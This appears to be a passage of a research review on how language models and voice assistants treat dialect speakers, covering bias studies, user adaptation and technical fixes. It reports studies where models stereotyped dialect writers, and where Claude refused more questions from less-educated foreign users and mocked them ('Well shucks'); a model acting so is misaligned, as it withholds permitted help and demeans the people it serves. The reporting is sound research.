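Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) avoided most of these difficulties in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* by using Wikipedia articles. They took 50 articles written in each of seven German dialects: Low German, North Frisian, Saterfrisian, Ripuarian, Rhine Franconian, Alemannic and Bavarian. GPT-4o translated them into standard German, and a native speaker checked and corrected every translation. Both versions of an article have the same content and much the same register, with little swearing.

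The ten models in the study then read a passage by "Writer A" and a passage by "Writer B", one in dialect and one in standard German. In the association task, the model had to assign each of ten adjectives to one of the writers. Five of the adjectives fitted a stereotype of dialect speakers, such as "uneducated", and five were opposites, such as "scholarly". The score for a trait is

bias = (share of the dialect writer's adjectives that fit the stereotype) + (share of the standard writer's adjectives that are opposites) − 1

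If the dialect writer gets four "uneducated" words and one "educated" word, and the other writer gets the reverse, the score is 4/5 + 4/5 − 1 = 0.6. Random choices would average 0, and the maximum is 1. GPT-5 Mini, which OpenAI released in 2025, scored 1.0 for lack of education. Nearly all the models showed significant bias on nearly all the traits. People in Germany tend to think of dialect speakers as friendly, but in this task most of the models with a significant bias on that trait gave the unfriendly adjectives to the dialect writer.

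In the decision task, the models wrote short profiles of both writers and then recommended, for example, which of them should apply for farm work and which for psychiatry. On education-related decisions, GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91, meaning it made the stereotypical choice more than 95% of the time.

These scores are close to the maximum partly because the models had to choose. A model with only a slight lean towards giving the dialect writer the farm job could still do so nearly every time, so the scores show how consistent the lean is, not how strong. The translations may also have had an advantage, since GPT-4o's prose might read more smoothly than a volunteer's Wikipedia article. But the bias isn't simply a reaction to strange-looking text. When the researchers compared standard German with a copy in which they had altered about half the words, the models showed less bias against the altered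 copy than against dialect on every trait except friendliness.

Bui and colleagues also ran both tasks without any passages, with a prompt saying only that one writer "writes in standard German" and the other in, say, the Alemannic dialect. Naming the dialect usually produced more bias than showing text written in it. In the decision task, 52 of 60 comparisons showed a significant difference, and in 88% of those the bias was greater when the dialect was named. In the association task, the figures were 44 of 60 and 70%. Kondapally and colleagues likewise found that the gap grew when the prompt named AAE.

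This looks like the opposite of what happened when Hofmann and colleagues named Black people and got a list of compliments. The difference is probably that the label here names a dialect rather than a race. Developers have worked hard to stop models from insulting racial groups but, as Bui and colleagues point out, they have mostly overlooked dialect. Another, simpler reason may be that a passage about a village church gives the model other things to go on, such as the writer's knowledge of architecture, whereas a label gives it only the dialect and whatever the training text contained about people who speak it.

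### Telling a model who is asking

Users sometimes reveal their background by mentioning their schooling or apologising for their English, and chatbots with a memory feature can carry these details into later conversations.

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested how a user's education, country and command of English affect a model's answers. They put short biographies of imaginary users, which varied these three traits, before multiple-choice questions and left the questions unchanged. The questions came from SciQ, the set of science exam questions that Pan and colleagues later rewrote in dialect, and from TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. The models were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the small Llama 3 8B.

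All three models were significantly less accurate on TruthfulQA when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English, and least accurate when it described a non-native speaker with little education. The pattern was weaker on the science questions. Claude got significantly more of them wrong for less educated users, but GPT-4's drop in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance. For highly educated users, the user's country made essentially no difference to how well GPT-4 or Llama 3 did, but Claude did worse when the user came from Iran.

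Claude also declined to answer almost 11% of the questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused no more often than usual. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users. One reply began "Well shucks, them's some mighty big scientific words", and in another Claude told the user that the question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village", although it had answered the same questions correctly for other people.

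Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may have taught models to withhold answers that might mislead someone. That would make the refusals misplaced caution, though it hardly explains replies like "well shucks". They also acknowledge that their biographies, most of which a language model wrote, were caricatures. Real users rarely introduce themselves as villagers and then ask an exam question. The study tested models from early 2024, so its results show how things could go wrong rather than how Claude behaves today.

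It also leaves open whether a model would treat people the same way if it had to infer their background from their writing. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared the effects of stated identity and dialect. They gave Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, small models from Google and Alibaba, the openings of 2,219 Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response to each. In some prompts the user stated an identity, such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". In others, the user stated no identity and wrote the instruction in AAE or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore.

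Users who said they were Black got more refusals, while those who gave the instruction in dialect got almost none. The answers to dialect instructions were slightly closer to the Wikipedia original than those to standard English instructions, but they also had more negative content, especially about politics and religion. Haq and Saldías think safety training has made the models respond cautiously to words such as "Black", but not to the dialect.

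So people who use a dialect do not always get less from a chatbot. Fewer refusals may be an improvement for a user who wants a straight answer about religion, but perhaps not for one who gets an ugly generalisation. The result may also be due to casual tone rather than dialect. The AAE instruction, which the researchers wrote themselves instead of getting it from a native speaker, began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", while the standard one was a bare command with no greeting. An equally casual request in standard English, such as "hey, can you help me out with this real quick", might have had the same effect, but without that control we can't tell whether tone or dialect made the difference.

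### Tone, typos and medical advice

Register alone can change the advice a model gives. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) took about 200 pat
questions, some from a Reddit forum where doctors answer and the rest from a set of artificial cancer cases. They altered each question in ways meant to leave the medical facts unchanged. A language model rewrote some messages in an anxious, uncertain tone and others in "colorful" language, meaning more dramatic or colloquial. Simple programs added typos or extra spaces, or changed the letter case. Four models, including GPT-4, then answered every version.

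The researchers recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or other resource. A model can give different advice when asked the same question twice, so they subtracted the rate at which that happened. The table shows what remained for advice about managing at home, in percentage points, averaged over the models.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Advice wrongly changed to managing at home |
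|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |

The figures in the last column are alarming, but they include changes in only one direction, as did Pan and colleagues' conditional figures for exam questions. Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so other answers must have improved. The researchers focus on lost care because a patient who stays at home with a serious illness usually comes to more harm than one who makes an unnecessary trip. That is a good reason to count those errors separately, but it does not show that colourful language makes advice worse on balance.

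Models changed their advice about seeing a clinician more often for female patients than for male patients, and more often wrongly advised women not to go. When the researchers removed every sign of gender and had the models guess it, the advice still differed between patients guessed to be men and those guessed to be women. The models seem to have picked up cues from the rest of the message, and a dialect speaker might worry about similar assumptions.

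In a separate test, the models diagnosed patients in more than 1,300 exam-style cases. Typos lowered their accuracy by about 7 points, as did capital letters, extra spaces and a change of the patient's gender. Such different alterations are unlikely to be equally confusing, so perhaps the models did worse on any version that differed from a familiar exam question, as may also have happened with MMLU. Gourabathina and colleagues used typos and spacing partly to represent patients with limited English, but people learning a language make different mistakes from people who mistype.

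No doctors read the altered messages in the 2025 paper, so it couldn't show how a person would have reacted to them. In a follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians judged several hundred cases in their original and altered forms, and none of them saw two versions of the same case. An answer counted as correct if it matched what the majority of three physicians had said about the original. On the originals, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the individual physicians 90.5%. Colourful language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5 32B's by 15.9. MedGemma 27B, a medical model, had the lowest accuracy on the originals, but no alteration lowered it by more than 3.6 points.

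A patient who writes more dramatically may also sound more ill, in which case different advice could be reasonable. The researchers therefore looked again at only those cases where the physicians' majority decision had stayed the same. Averaged over two changes of tone and two of gender, accuracy moved as follows:

| | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 |
| MedGemma 27B | −1.3 |
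| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | −14.2 |

The physicians were steady partly because the researchers had picked cases on which each physician answered consistently. The models' losses are still informative because they vary so much between models that which chatbot a patient uses could matter more than how she words her question.

Most of these models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the altered wording often made this worse. The earlier paper, in which patients wrongly stayed at home, tested mostly different models and set out to count lost care, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The two studies suggest that tone makes medical advice less reliable, but they don't show whether emotional patients generally get too little care or too much.

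*Sense and Sensitivity* appeared in September 2026 but tested models from 2024 and 2025, and none of the other studies of tone, judgement or refusals described here tested a 2026 model. Neither medical study included a dialect. Nobody seems to have compared the advice given for "my chest be hurting" and "my chest keeps hurting" with what physicians say it should be. A patient could hardly detect a difference herself, because she sees only the answer to the message she sent.

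## How people change what they say to machines that misunderstand them

Most research on how dialect speakers adapt to machines concerns speech, perhaps because failures are easy to notice there, as when a voice assistant calls the wrong person or answers "Sorry, I didn't get that." Changes in how people speak are also fairly easy to study, because a recording captures them.

### Talking differently to a voice assistant

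For *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) had 30 African Americans keep a two-week diary of their use of voice technology. They sent in short videos and answered questions on their phones, sometimes right after using an assistant or dictating a message. Twenty-eight said they had changed how they talked to get different results. One man said it usually worked to "talk real clear" and avoid the slang he normally used.

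In the study, 93% of participants said they had changed how they talked to voice technology, but this figure doesn't describe African Americans in general. The researchers used a screening survey to select only people who had errors with voice technology and believed that the way they spoke caused them. The question also covered any change people had ever made, so someone who once repeated a command more slowly counts the same as someone who drops her dialect every day. Even in this group, opinions differed on the reason. Of 28 who answered, 15 agreed that they had to change their speech because the technology doesn't understand people from their racial group, and nine disagreed, eight of them strongly.

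In *African American English speakers' pitch variation and rate adjustments*, Cohn and Mengesha (2024) measured how speakers of African American English change their speech for a voice assistant. Participants asked questions while imagining that they were talking to an assistant, to a close friend or relative, and to a stranger. According to the journal's publisher, AIP Publishing, 19 adults took part, all of whom had had trouble with voice technology. They spoke more slowly and with less variation in pitch to the imagined assistant than to the imagined people.

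Speaking slowly and in a monotone is restyling only in a loose sense, since a person can say "my chest be hurting" that way without changing its grammar. There is also no sign in the result that speakers left content out. The study found no link between the adjustments and how often speakers reported recognition errors. If being misheard had taught them to slow down, those with the most trouble should have slowed down the most. With 19 speakers, the study could easily have missed a modest link, but perhaps people have a particular way of talking to machines, whatever their dialect. Mengesha and colleagues mention an earlier study in which speakers lengthened their vowels after a recognition error, a change unrelated to regional dialect.

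*It's Kind of Like Code-Switching* (Harrington, Garg and colleagues, 2022) offers better evidence that people change their words and grammar. Thirty Black adults aged 50 or over, from lower-income neighbourhoods in Chicago and Detroit, kept a diary of health questions for five days and later put health questions to a Google Home smart speaker. Many said they had to avoid contractions such as "gonna" and words such as "fixin", and some spoke with less inflection. One woman said "You do have to change your diction" and "No ebonic". Another participant compared it to the code-switching that Black people do "all the time", depending on who they are talking to.

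"Gonna" is casual in most varieties of English, so some of this is a change of register rather than dialect. Both kinds of change took effort. One participant said she would have to write her questions down before asking them. Another wanted the answer straight away and said that working out how to ask was "defeating my purpose".

Some participants assumed from the start that they would need to speak something closer to standard English. Many said before trying the device that it would not understand them, although 17 of the 30 had never used a smart speaker. The device had not yet shown them any incompetence, as a strict reading of Dotson's account would require, but on Warman's looser reading, decades of having to code-switch with people might be reason enough to expect trouble.

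Harrington and colleagues go further and argue that cultural background explains more of the breakdowns than unfamiliarity with the device does. Their evidence for this is weak. All but two participants had trouble with the phrase that wakes the device, often because they said "Google" or "Hi Google" instead of "Hey Google", which any newcomer might do. The device also cut people off before they had finished, which could happen to a slow speaker of any dialect. A comparison group of white people of the same age would have helped show how much of the trouble came from dialect.

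### When rewording changes the question

Harrington and colleagues describe participants who changed the syntax or speed of a question while keeping its content. But in two of their examples of rewording, the content also changed.

One participant told the device that they used several blood pressure medicines but couldn't "think of the name", and asked for some names. The device replied that it did not know how to help. The participant tried again with "I want you to tell me the blood pressure medications on the market" and got a list of eight. The second request left out that the participant was already taking several of these medicines and couldn't remember which, details a pharmacist would want to know. In the other example, a woman asked how to find out whether she was diabetic and didn't get a useful answer. She then asked a different question, "what do I do if I'm diabetic", and the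 answer happened to include the early signs she had wanted to know about.

The blood pressure question is the clearest case of trimming in this research, although Harrington and colleagues classify it as a repair. It is a weaker case of testimonial smothering. The first wording has little that is specific to AAE, and the device may have failed because the request was long and indirect. A standard English speaker might have met the same failure and shortened the request too. The participant may also have dropped the detail only because a short command seemed more likely to work, without expecting the detail to be misunderstood.

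In another exchange, a participant asked, "I'm a borderline diabetic, is there any information on preventions for diabetes?" The device registered the question only up to "information" and gave a general answer about glucose intolerance. Participants concluded from such interruptions that they had to be "precise" and plan what they would say. This experience gives people a reason to say less in their next question, but the researchers did not measure whether later questions were shorter.

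Many participants wanted to mention their race and sex, because they believed that the healthy range for something like blood pressure is often different for Black Americans. One planned to describe herself as a 62-year-old African American woman who was obese and pre-diabetic, and to ask what numbers she should be looking for. Questions of this kind often got the reply "Sorry, I don't understand". The easiest way to get an answer would have been to leave out the personal details, but they were the point of the question. Harrington and colleagues don't report how many people left them out. The sessions took place in 2020 and early 2021. A current chatbot would probably accept a question like hers, so the pressure to leave out such details has probably eased.

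### Giving up on a question or a device

Some of Harrington's participants abandoned a question once they realised that the device would not understand them, and asked about something else. Harrington and colleagues attribute this partly to the effort of code-switching. Restyling and withdrawal may therefore be connected, since a person who could get an answer by changing how she talks may decide that the answer isn't worth the effort. The researchers don't say how often this happened, and a participant who drops a question in a research session can still ask her doctor later.

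In the diary study, people more often gave up on speech than on the task itself. Seven of 22 participants who explained their dissatisfaction said they did the task by hand instead, for example by opening the timer app or typing a message. The typed message still included everything they wanted to say, but it took some extra time. Similarly, the tenant with the leak might ring an advice line after a chatbot had failed her. That would be a nuisance, but she would lose much more if the line were closed.

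*This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) cites research by Pospisil and colleagues on people who find the labour and worry of using a voice assistant excessive. About 76% of them will never go back to using one. This figure is also conditional, because it leaves out everyone who finds the effort tolerable. If 5% of users find it excessive, fewer than 4% of all users leave for this reason, and if half do, 38% leave.

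Liang and Wassink's own survey covers 215 speakers of under-represented dialects in Atlanta, Miami Beach, Tucson and the Gulf Coast of Mississippi and Louisiana. It is much broader than the earlier studies, with participants including Black Americans, French Creole speakers, Caribbean Hispanic people and Native Americans. Most felt that voice technology does not account for their cultural background and that they constantly have to adjust to make it work. They reported code-switching and exaggerating their pronunciation. Yet they still expected the technology to work well and were very willing to help improve it.

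That willingness is weak evidence against the idea that dialect speakers are giving up on voice technology in large numbers, because everyone in the survey used it regularly. Mengesha and colleagues also accepted only people who used it at least a few times a month, so neither study could include people who had already given up on voice assistants. Harrington and colleagues did include people who had never used a smart speaker, but many of them may never have wanted one.

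### What restyling costs

Research on code-switching between people suggests why the effort matters. Harrington and colleagues review work that describes Black Americans' code-switching as a way to counter stereotypes, advance at work and, in some circumstances, stay physically safe. One of the works they quote lists its harms as "coping fatigue, confusion, missteps and distraction". Liang and Wassink add that speakers of two dialects may have to use mental effort to suppress the one that doesn't suit the setting. None of this work measures the size of the burden, and a conversation with a smart speaker lacks most of what makes code-switching at work so tiring, such as the risk of losing a promotion.

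People do mind it, though. Mengesha and colleagues asked their 30 participants how they felt when voice technology made errors and when they changed their speech to suit it. The table shows how many reported each emotion.

| Emotion | When the technology made errors | When they changed how they spoke |
|---|---|---|
| Frustrated | 23 | 16 |
| Bothered | 17 | 20 |
| Disappointed | 16 | 12 |
| Angry | 15 | 10 |

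Five people also felt self-conscious when they changed how they spoke. A young woman from Baltimore objected to having to change "how I speak and who I am, just to talk to technology", which is close to what Falbo and LaCroix mean by cultural smothering. But Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that almost anyone is frustrated when a phone calls the wrong person, and that this might happen as often to speakers of other dialects.

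Wenzel and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Race Psychological Responses to Failures of Automatic Speech Recognition*, ran the comparison that the diary study lacks. They recruited 54 Black and 54 white Americans who used voice technology at least several times a week, and told them they were testing a new assistant. In fact, a researcher on the video call played prepared replies in an artificial voice. Half of each group heard one wrong reply and the other half heard five. Five wrong replies gave an error rate of about 36%, which was based on earlier research in which commercial systems got 35% of Black speakers' words wrong and 19% of white speakers'.

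Black participants who heard five errors were more self-conscious than those who heard one, were in a less positive mood, and had lower self-esteem both as individuals and as members of their social groups. They rated the assistant 4.46 on average, compared with 5.30 among those who heard one error. White participants were mostly unaffected. Their self-esteem as individuals was somewhat lower after five errors, but the effect was smaller than for Black participants. They rated the assistant 5.06 on average after five errors and 4.77 after one, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

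Because the researchers had fixed the errors in advance, nobody's accent or grammar could have caused them. The difference must come from what the same failure means to different people. Wenzel and colleagues think the failure reminds Black users of stereotypes about how they speak, as a small slight from a person would. The experiment is the best evidence that being misunderstood by a machine hurts some groups more than others.

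The study by Wenzel and colleagues comes close to showing self-silencing but does not show it, because participants followed prompts on slides, such as asking for a restaurant or a song. They had little to leave out and no real choice about whether to ask. Wenzel and colleagues leave code-switching and disengagement to later research. They also compared people by race rather than dialect, so their Black participants may have included people who speak only standard English.

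Three of the five wrong replies in the experiment were admissions of failure, such as "I didn't understand what you said". The other two were confident mistakes, in which the assistant played "Hello" by Adele instead of Lionel Richie and set a timer for 13 seconds instead of 30. In Dotson's terms, a listener who admits that she hasn't understood is more competent than one who doesn't notice. The experiment can't show which kind of error caused the harm, so a chatbot that keeps asking for clarification might protect the tenant from bad advice and still make her feel worse about how she writes.

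### Blaming oneself

Many of Harrington's participants blamed themselves for the breakdowns because they felt that they lacked technical skill or needed to be more specific. In the diary study, five of the 30 participants blamed the way they had spoken, although most blamed the technology. Liang and Wassink found people who recognised that the systems were not made for people like them but still felt inadequate when the systems failed.

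Self-blame makes it harder to tell whether someone is smothering her testimony. A person who thinks the machine is fine and she is bad at using it may leave out the same facts as Dotson's speakers, but she doesn't see her audience as incompetent, as they do. Her silence could still be called smothering on the grounds that the machine's ignorance is the real cause, but then smothering would no longer depend on how the speaker sees her audience. Researchers who ask people why they left something out should therefore expect some to say "I'm no good with these things", and will have to decide whether to count that as smothering.

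Wenzel and Kaufman (2024), in *Designing for Harm Reduction*, looked for ways to reduce such harm. They interviewed 16 people in Pittsburgh who had had bad experiences with a voice assistant, most of whom had more than one language or culture, and asked them to draw the assistant as a person. One woman drew red sparks bursting out of hers to show the harm it had done her. Wenzel and Kaufman suggest that an assistant should take the blame for its errors, show cultural sensitivity and occasionally affirm something positive about the user's identity. These proposals are based on a small group. Taking the blame seems the most promising, because the errors are in fact the assistant's. An affirmation after an error could easily sound patronising and would not get the person an answer.

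### Corrections to typed text

Some software also suggests changes to what people type. Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Should AI Mimic People?*, interviewed 13 Black Americans about autocorrect, grammar checkers and ChatGPT. They also watched each participant type gossip for three minutes, as if texting a best friend, and then discussed with them the changes Google Docs suggested.

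The participants found many of these tools' corrections hurtful. Spellcheckers put red lines under the participants' names and the names of people they knew. One woman said she hated "that red squiggly thing" and felt self-conscious about using a word it had marked. Another expected that if she typed "fleek" (as in "on fleek", meaning exactly right), the software would ask whether she meant "flake". She concluded that "it wasn't built for us". A third said the corrections made Black people feel that they "don't know how to talk properly".

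They kept using AAE, undoing the changes and treating the problem as a defect in the software. One participant, objecting to the software's restyling of her private messages, described autocorrect as making her "uncode" switch. But the participants were writing to friends, so this is limited evidence against self-silencing in typed text. A writer has good reason to restore "fleek" when her friend understands it, but she would gain nothing by insisting on it if a chatbot misread the word.

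When writing to employers or clients, many participants valued tools that made their emails look professional. One said that such tools could help people get a foot in the door. Her parents, whose first language is not English, used the suggestions when they wrote to business vendors. Another participant said that with the help of Grammarly, a writing assistant, "now you sound like an American person, or like a Caucasian person", though she added that the two are not the same. In all these cases, the writer changes her style for human readers. She may lose something by doing so, but she chooses the change for her own purpose and keeps her content.

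AI suggestions can also change people's writing without any correction or misunderstanding. In an experiment whose abstract is in the US National Science Foundation's public repository, 118 people from India and the United States wrote with and without AI suggestions, and the suggestions led the Indian participants to adopt Western writing styles. In another experiment listed there, 200 people introduced themselves with the help of a model tuned to favour certain topics, such as work. The results suggest that this may change what people write about. Neither experiment shows self-silencing. Because the suggestions themselves may be the cause, a researcher who finds less dialect, or different content, in text written with AI can't assume that the writer feared being misunderstood.

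### Avoiding a subject with ChatGPT

Two remarks in the interviews by Basoah and colleagues, both from a graduate student in informatics, come closer to the tenant's situation. She said that a colleague did not feel comfortable using AAE with ChatGPT because ChatGPT doesn't always recognise it, although the colleague texts in AAE and would rather use it with ChatGPT too. The account is second-hand, so it isn't clear whether the colleague switches to standard English, which would be restyling, or avoids ChatGPT, which would be withdrawal.

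The student also said that she avoids using AI for anything explicitly to do with her race, and that she would not ask ChatGPT for a lesson plan about Black history. She expects it would list the highlights of an event and leave out the consequences, as she thinks history books do. Like Harvin in the library, she withdraws from a subject, though not from the chatbot itself.

But she expects a poor answer however she words the request, so her reason is unrelated to dialect. She is also withholding a question, not testimony. Her expectation comes mostly from books, so it might be wrong about the ChatGPT of her day, let alone a current model, but it is still reasonable on Warman's terms.

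Her case also shows how little we can sometimes infer from the number of people in a group who use chatbots. If Black Americans use them at least as much as white Americans do, that is good evidence against wholesale withdrawal. But any survey would count her as a user, along with the tenant who trimmed her message. Basoah and colleagues add that many of their participants disliked their writing tools but kept using them because they had no better alternative. People can therefore use a tool often while resenting it a good deal, and perhaps while holding back what they would otherwise say.

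### What people type to chatbots and to people

In typed chat, unlike in speech, people seem to be less careful with a machine than with a person. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares messages sent to human agents with messages sent to assistants based on language models. The messages to humans scored 14.5% higher for politeness and formality and 5.3% higher for grammar, and their vocabulary was slightly richer. The paper suggests that people relax because they see chatbots as less socially sensitive or less able to pick up nuance.

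These averages cover all users together, so they don't show what dialect speakers do. The grammar score is also hard to interpret for dialect speakers, because it measures whether grammar is "fluent and correct", and someone applying the rules of standard English would mark down "my landlord been knowing". A lower score for messages to chatbots could come from haste and missing words, or from people feeling freer to write in their own dialect when no person is reading. The second would be the opposite of what Falbo and LaCroix fear.

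*Mind the Gap* also reports that messages to chatbots contained about as much substantive detail and emotional expression as messages to humans. This is the closest thing to a test for trimming in typed text, and it is evidence against the idea that people in general tell chatbots less. It also doesn't support the idea that people confide in chatbots more, at least when they are trying to get an issue resolved. But a score for detail doesn't measure what the writer left out. The tenant's trimmed message mentions a leak, a rotting floor and a landlord who wants money, so it would probably score well. The average could also stay about the same if a minority of users held back while everyone else wrote as usual.

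*Mind the Style* (2026) found that neither a chatbot's communication style nor how often people normally used chatbots made a significant difference to the average length of their messages. So people don't seem to write less merely because a chatbot has a different manner. But the study compared only styles, and nobody in that comparison had to learn that the chatbot would misunderstand a particular fact.

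No published study appears to have measured what dialect speakers leave out when they type to a chatbot. Counting words would not be enough, because leaving out an important fact may barely shorten a message. The tenant's trimmed message has 23 words and her full one has 25, but the trimmed one omits the fact that could save her the cost of the floor.

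## Building models that understand dialect

The tenant with the leak would have little reason to restyle or trim her message if the chatbot understood it as she first wrote it. Input adaptation moves the work of code-switching from the user to the model. Developers can translate her message before the model answers it, train the model on dialect, or adjust the model while it runs. Which of these is likely to help depends partly on where models lose dialect.

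### Where dialect gets lost

Dialect text is hard to obtain, even for researchers. For *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) wanted to train models on many varieties of English, so they turned to the International Corpus of English, which holds about a million words of speech and writing for each variety. They obtained 18 varieties, and some of the teams that hold the others never replied. The 18 varieties contain about 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas developers pretrain large models on trillions.

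Developers also filter web text before pretraining to remove hateful or sexual material. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four such filters on sentences from the web. Among sentences flagged by at least one filter, one filter, a list of sexual words, caught 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning people who are not transgender. Two linguistics students who read a sample would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged.

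These figures concern who a sentence mentions, not the dialect it uses, so they can't show that filters remove African American English (AAE). It is reasonable to suspect that they do, because software that detects offensive language wrongly flags tweets in AAE more often than other tweets. Researchers could test this by running the filters on matched texts in AAE and standard English and comparing how much of each gets through.

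Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at handling dialect. Developers often fine-tune with a reward model, a program that learns from people's choices between pairs of replies and then scores new ones. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. When they used a set of rules to rewrite the prompts and replies in AAE, the models scored the better reply higher 4 percentage points less often on average. For the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model gave a refusal the higher score. For "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it gave the higher score to a reply that said the PIN was 1234.

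But Mire and colleagues rewrote the replies as well as the prompts, so their result doesn't show how well a reward model judges a standard English reply to an AAE prompt, which is the usual situation in a chatbot's training.

All 17 models also scored standard English text higher than the rule-made AAE. On 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, six models scored standard English higher, nine scored AAE higher, and two showed no clear preference. The models may therefore have scored the rule-made AAE lower partly because the rules produce odd sentences. The human-written pairs don't isolate the effect of dialect either, because most are the tweet pairs that Harvey and colleagues criticised for differing in swearing and punctuation.

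### Translating the question first

The simplest remedy leaves the model as it is and changes what it receives. Klisura, Bernaga Torres and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Agent Framework for Mitigating Dialect Biases in Privacy Policy Question-Answering Systems*, built a system that answers questions about privacy policies, such as whether an app sells its users' data. It uses one language model under two sets of instructions, as a dialect expert and as a privacy expert:

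1. The dialect expert gets a short description of the user's dialect and translates the question into standard English.
2. The privacy expert answers the translated question from the text of the policy.
3. The dialect expert compares the answer with the original question and accepts it or objects.
4. If it objects, the privacy expert revises the answer, at most twice.

The table gives GPT-4o-mini's results on one set of questions. Scores are out of 100 and fall when the model misses a relevant sentence in the policy or picks an irrelevant one.

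| Method | Standard English | Rural AAE | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question asked directly | 39.4 | 34.4 | 5.0 |
| Worked examples added to the prompt | 60.5 | 57.3 | 3.2 |
| Translation and checking | 60.1 | 58.8 | 1.3 |

The gap narrowed considerably, but most of the rise in scores has little to do with dialect, since a few worked examples raised the standard English score just as much.

Translation alone did not achieve this. Across all the dialects, GPT-4o-mini's first answers scored an average of 53 and its final answers 59. The check changed 23% of the answers, correcting about 15 in every 100 but making five or six correct answers wrong. Each question also needs at least three calls to the model instead of one, which makes the system slower and more expensive.

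Klisura and colleagues made their dialect questions with the rewriting program Multi-VALUE, so every question began in standard English and the translator only had to undo the changes. Nobody wrote the tenant's message in standard English first. A translator could turn "My landlord been knowing about the leak" into any of these:

- "My landlord knows about the leak."
- "My landlord has known about the leak."
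- "My landlord has known about the leak for a long time."

All three are fluent, but only the third includes the fact that could save her from paying for the floor. The usual automatic checks would lower the second sentence's score only slightly for omitting it, because they count the words a translation shares with a reference version, and the second sentence shares most of its words with the third.

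The third translation could also be wrong, because the written "been" is ambiguous. Once a translator chooses "has known", the model that answers may have no reason to ask what she meant. Checking the answer against her original message might catch the mistake, but a model that both translates and checks may well misread "been" twice.

Other evidence on translation is less encouraging. Pan and colleagues report that when Lin and colleagues tried translating AAE into standard English within the prompt, significant gaps remained.

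### Training on dialect

Developers can also train the model itself to handle dialect. In data augmentation, they rewrite questions that have known answers using dialect grammar, keep the answers and train the model on the result. Pan and colleagues suggest starting with the few grammar rules that lower accuracy most. Nine of the 20 rules that significantly lowered accuracy in their tests occur in more than one dialect, so training the model on one of those nine might help speakers of several dialects.

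*DADA* (Liu, Held and Yang, 2023) compared ways of training RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to understand dialect. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. After training on standard English alone, the model scored 83.4% in AAE and 86.2% in standard English. Training on a mixture raised the AAE score to 84.8% but lowered the standard English score to 85.6%. Training on standard English first and AAE afterwards gave the best scores of the three, 86.2% in AAE and 87.4% in standard English, so improving a model's performance in dialect doesn't have to worsen its performance in standard English.

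However, the same rules produced both the training and test sentences. Lin and colleagues found that AAE written by people lowers accuracy more than rule-made AAE does, so a model that has learned the rules may still perform poorly on real messages. This kind of augmentation also teaches the model that dialect grammar never changes the answer. That is correct for a missing "is" but could be wrong for "been knowing", so developers would also need examples in which the answer depends on how long somebody has known something.

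Some gains in understanding dialect don't require training on dialect text. In *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, Srivastava and Chiang (2026) gave the 2023 model Llama-2-7B more pretraining on German, Italian and Arabic web text. They added random spelling errors to the text in one version and left it unaltered in another, then tested the model on nine tasks in dialects of the three languages. The misspelled text raised its dialect scores by an average of 4.3 points, and the unaltered text raised them by 2.8. About two-thirds of the improvement may therefore have come simply from more training in the language.

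Random misspellings helped most in German, where the dialect texts differed from the standard largely in spelling. They would probably help less with AAE, since Lin and colleagues found that typos lowered the larger models' accuracy less than AAE did.

Training on real dialect text avoids artificial sentences but can damage what the model has already learned. Painter and colleagues further pretrained three models on their 18 varieties of English, then trained them to follow instructions again. The table shows percentage scores on a set of language tasks in standard English and on the same tasks rewritten in AAE.

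| Model | Standard English, before | Standard English, after | AAE, before | AAE, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.4 | 64.0 | 56.1 | 65.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.9 | 49.3 | 43.2 | 43.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.8 | 50.8 | 52.8 | 43.7 |

Standard English scores fell for all three models, and only Qwen improved much in AAE. Qwen then scored higher in AAE than in standard English, so these scores probably reflect more than how well it handles dialect. The collection also consists mainly of formal and semi-formal language, such as legal proceedings and scripted broadcasts, which is a poor guide to how people write to a chatbot about everyday problems.

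### Small modules for dialect grammar

An adapter is a small set of numbers that developers add to a finished model and train while leaving the model's original numbers unchanged. *TADA* (2023) proposes dialect adapters that work alongside adapters for particular tasks, so that developers don't have to handle dialect separately for each task.

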